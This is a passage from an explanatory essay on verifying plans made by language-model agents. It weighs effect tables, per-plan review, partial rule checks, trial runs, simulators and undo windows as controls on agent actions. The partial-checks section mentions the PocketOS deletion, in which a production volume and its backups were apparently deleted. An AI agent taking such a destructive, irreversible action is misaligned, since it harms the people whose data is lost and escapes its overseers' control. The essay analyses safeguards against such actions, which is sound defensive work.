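Guan and colleagues argue that correcting a table is no harder than correcting a plan, because a person checking a plan has to keep the preconditions and effects in mind anyway. Once the table is right, nobody has to make the same correction again. If reading and correcting the household table took eight hours and checking a plan by hand took ten minutes, the table would start to save time after 48 plans, the number of tasks in their experiment.

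This calculation assumes that actions keep the same effects. Mashing a potato will have the same effects next year, but an update can change what a command does overnight. If a team changes ten tools a week and needs ten minutes to revise the entry for each, keeping the table current takes as long as checking ten plans. An effect missing from the table can also let through every plan that uses the action, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a problem in one plan lets through only that plan.

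Sometimes neither approach is feasible. A company moves its data off an old, undocumented system only once, so building a table would take more work than it saved, and there may be nobody left who knows enough to check the plan. For tasks that rest on unspoken judgement, such as writing an essay, nobody can write a sound verifier. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a good critic, because there is nothing reliable to compare its verdicts with.

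### What partial checks can catch

A partial check can still be useful. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the specialists who plan space missions, each of whom can certify only that they have no objection from their own point of view. A program that blocks the deletion of any volume used by production needs only that one fact about each volume. It would have stopped the PocketOS deletion without a full account of what deletion does. Users can rely on its rejections as much as on that fact, but can conclude from an acceptance only that the plan doesn't break that rule.

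Several partial checks catch more errors if they fail for different reasons. If one check catches 50 percent of harmful plans and another, independent one catches 60 percent, together they catch 80 percent. The combined rate is lower if both checks are programs that read the same faulty table, because the table's errors can make both miss the same plans.

A trial run is therefore useful because it can reveal effects that nobody listed. For example, deleting a volume in a copy of the system would show the backups disappearing, provided the copy stored its backups in the same place. Simulators are less dependable here because whoever writes one, perhaps with a language model's help, can leave out the same effect as someone listing effects in a table.

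Being able to undo an action, as with Railway's 48-hour delay, protects against effects that no table, simulator or trial run included. But nobody can reliably recall an email or get money back from a stranger, so actions like those should go into the table first.
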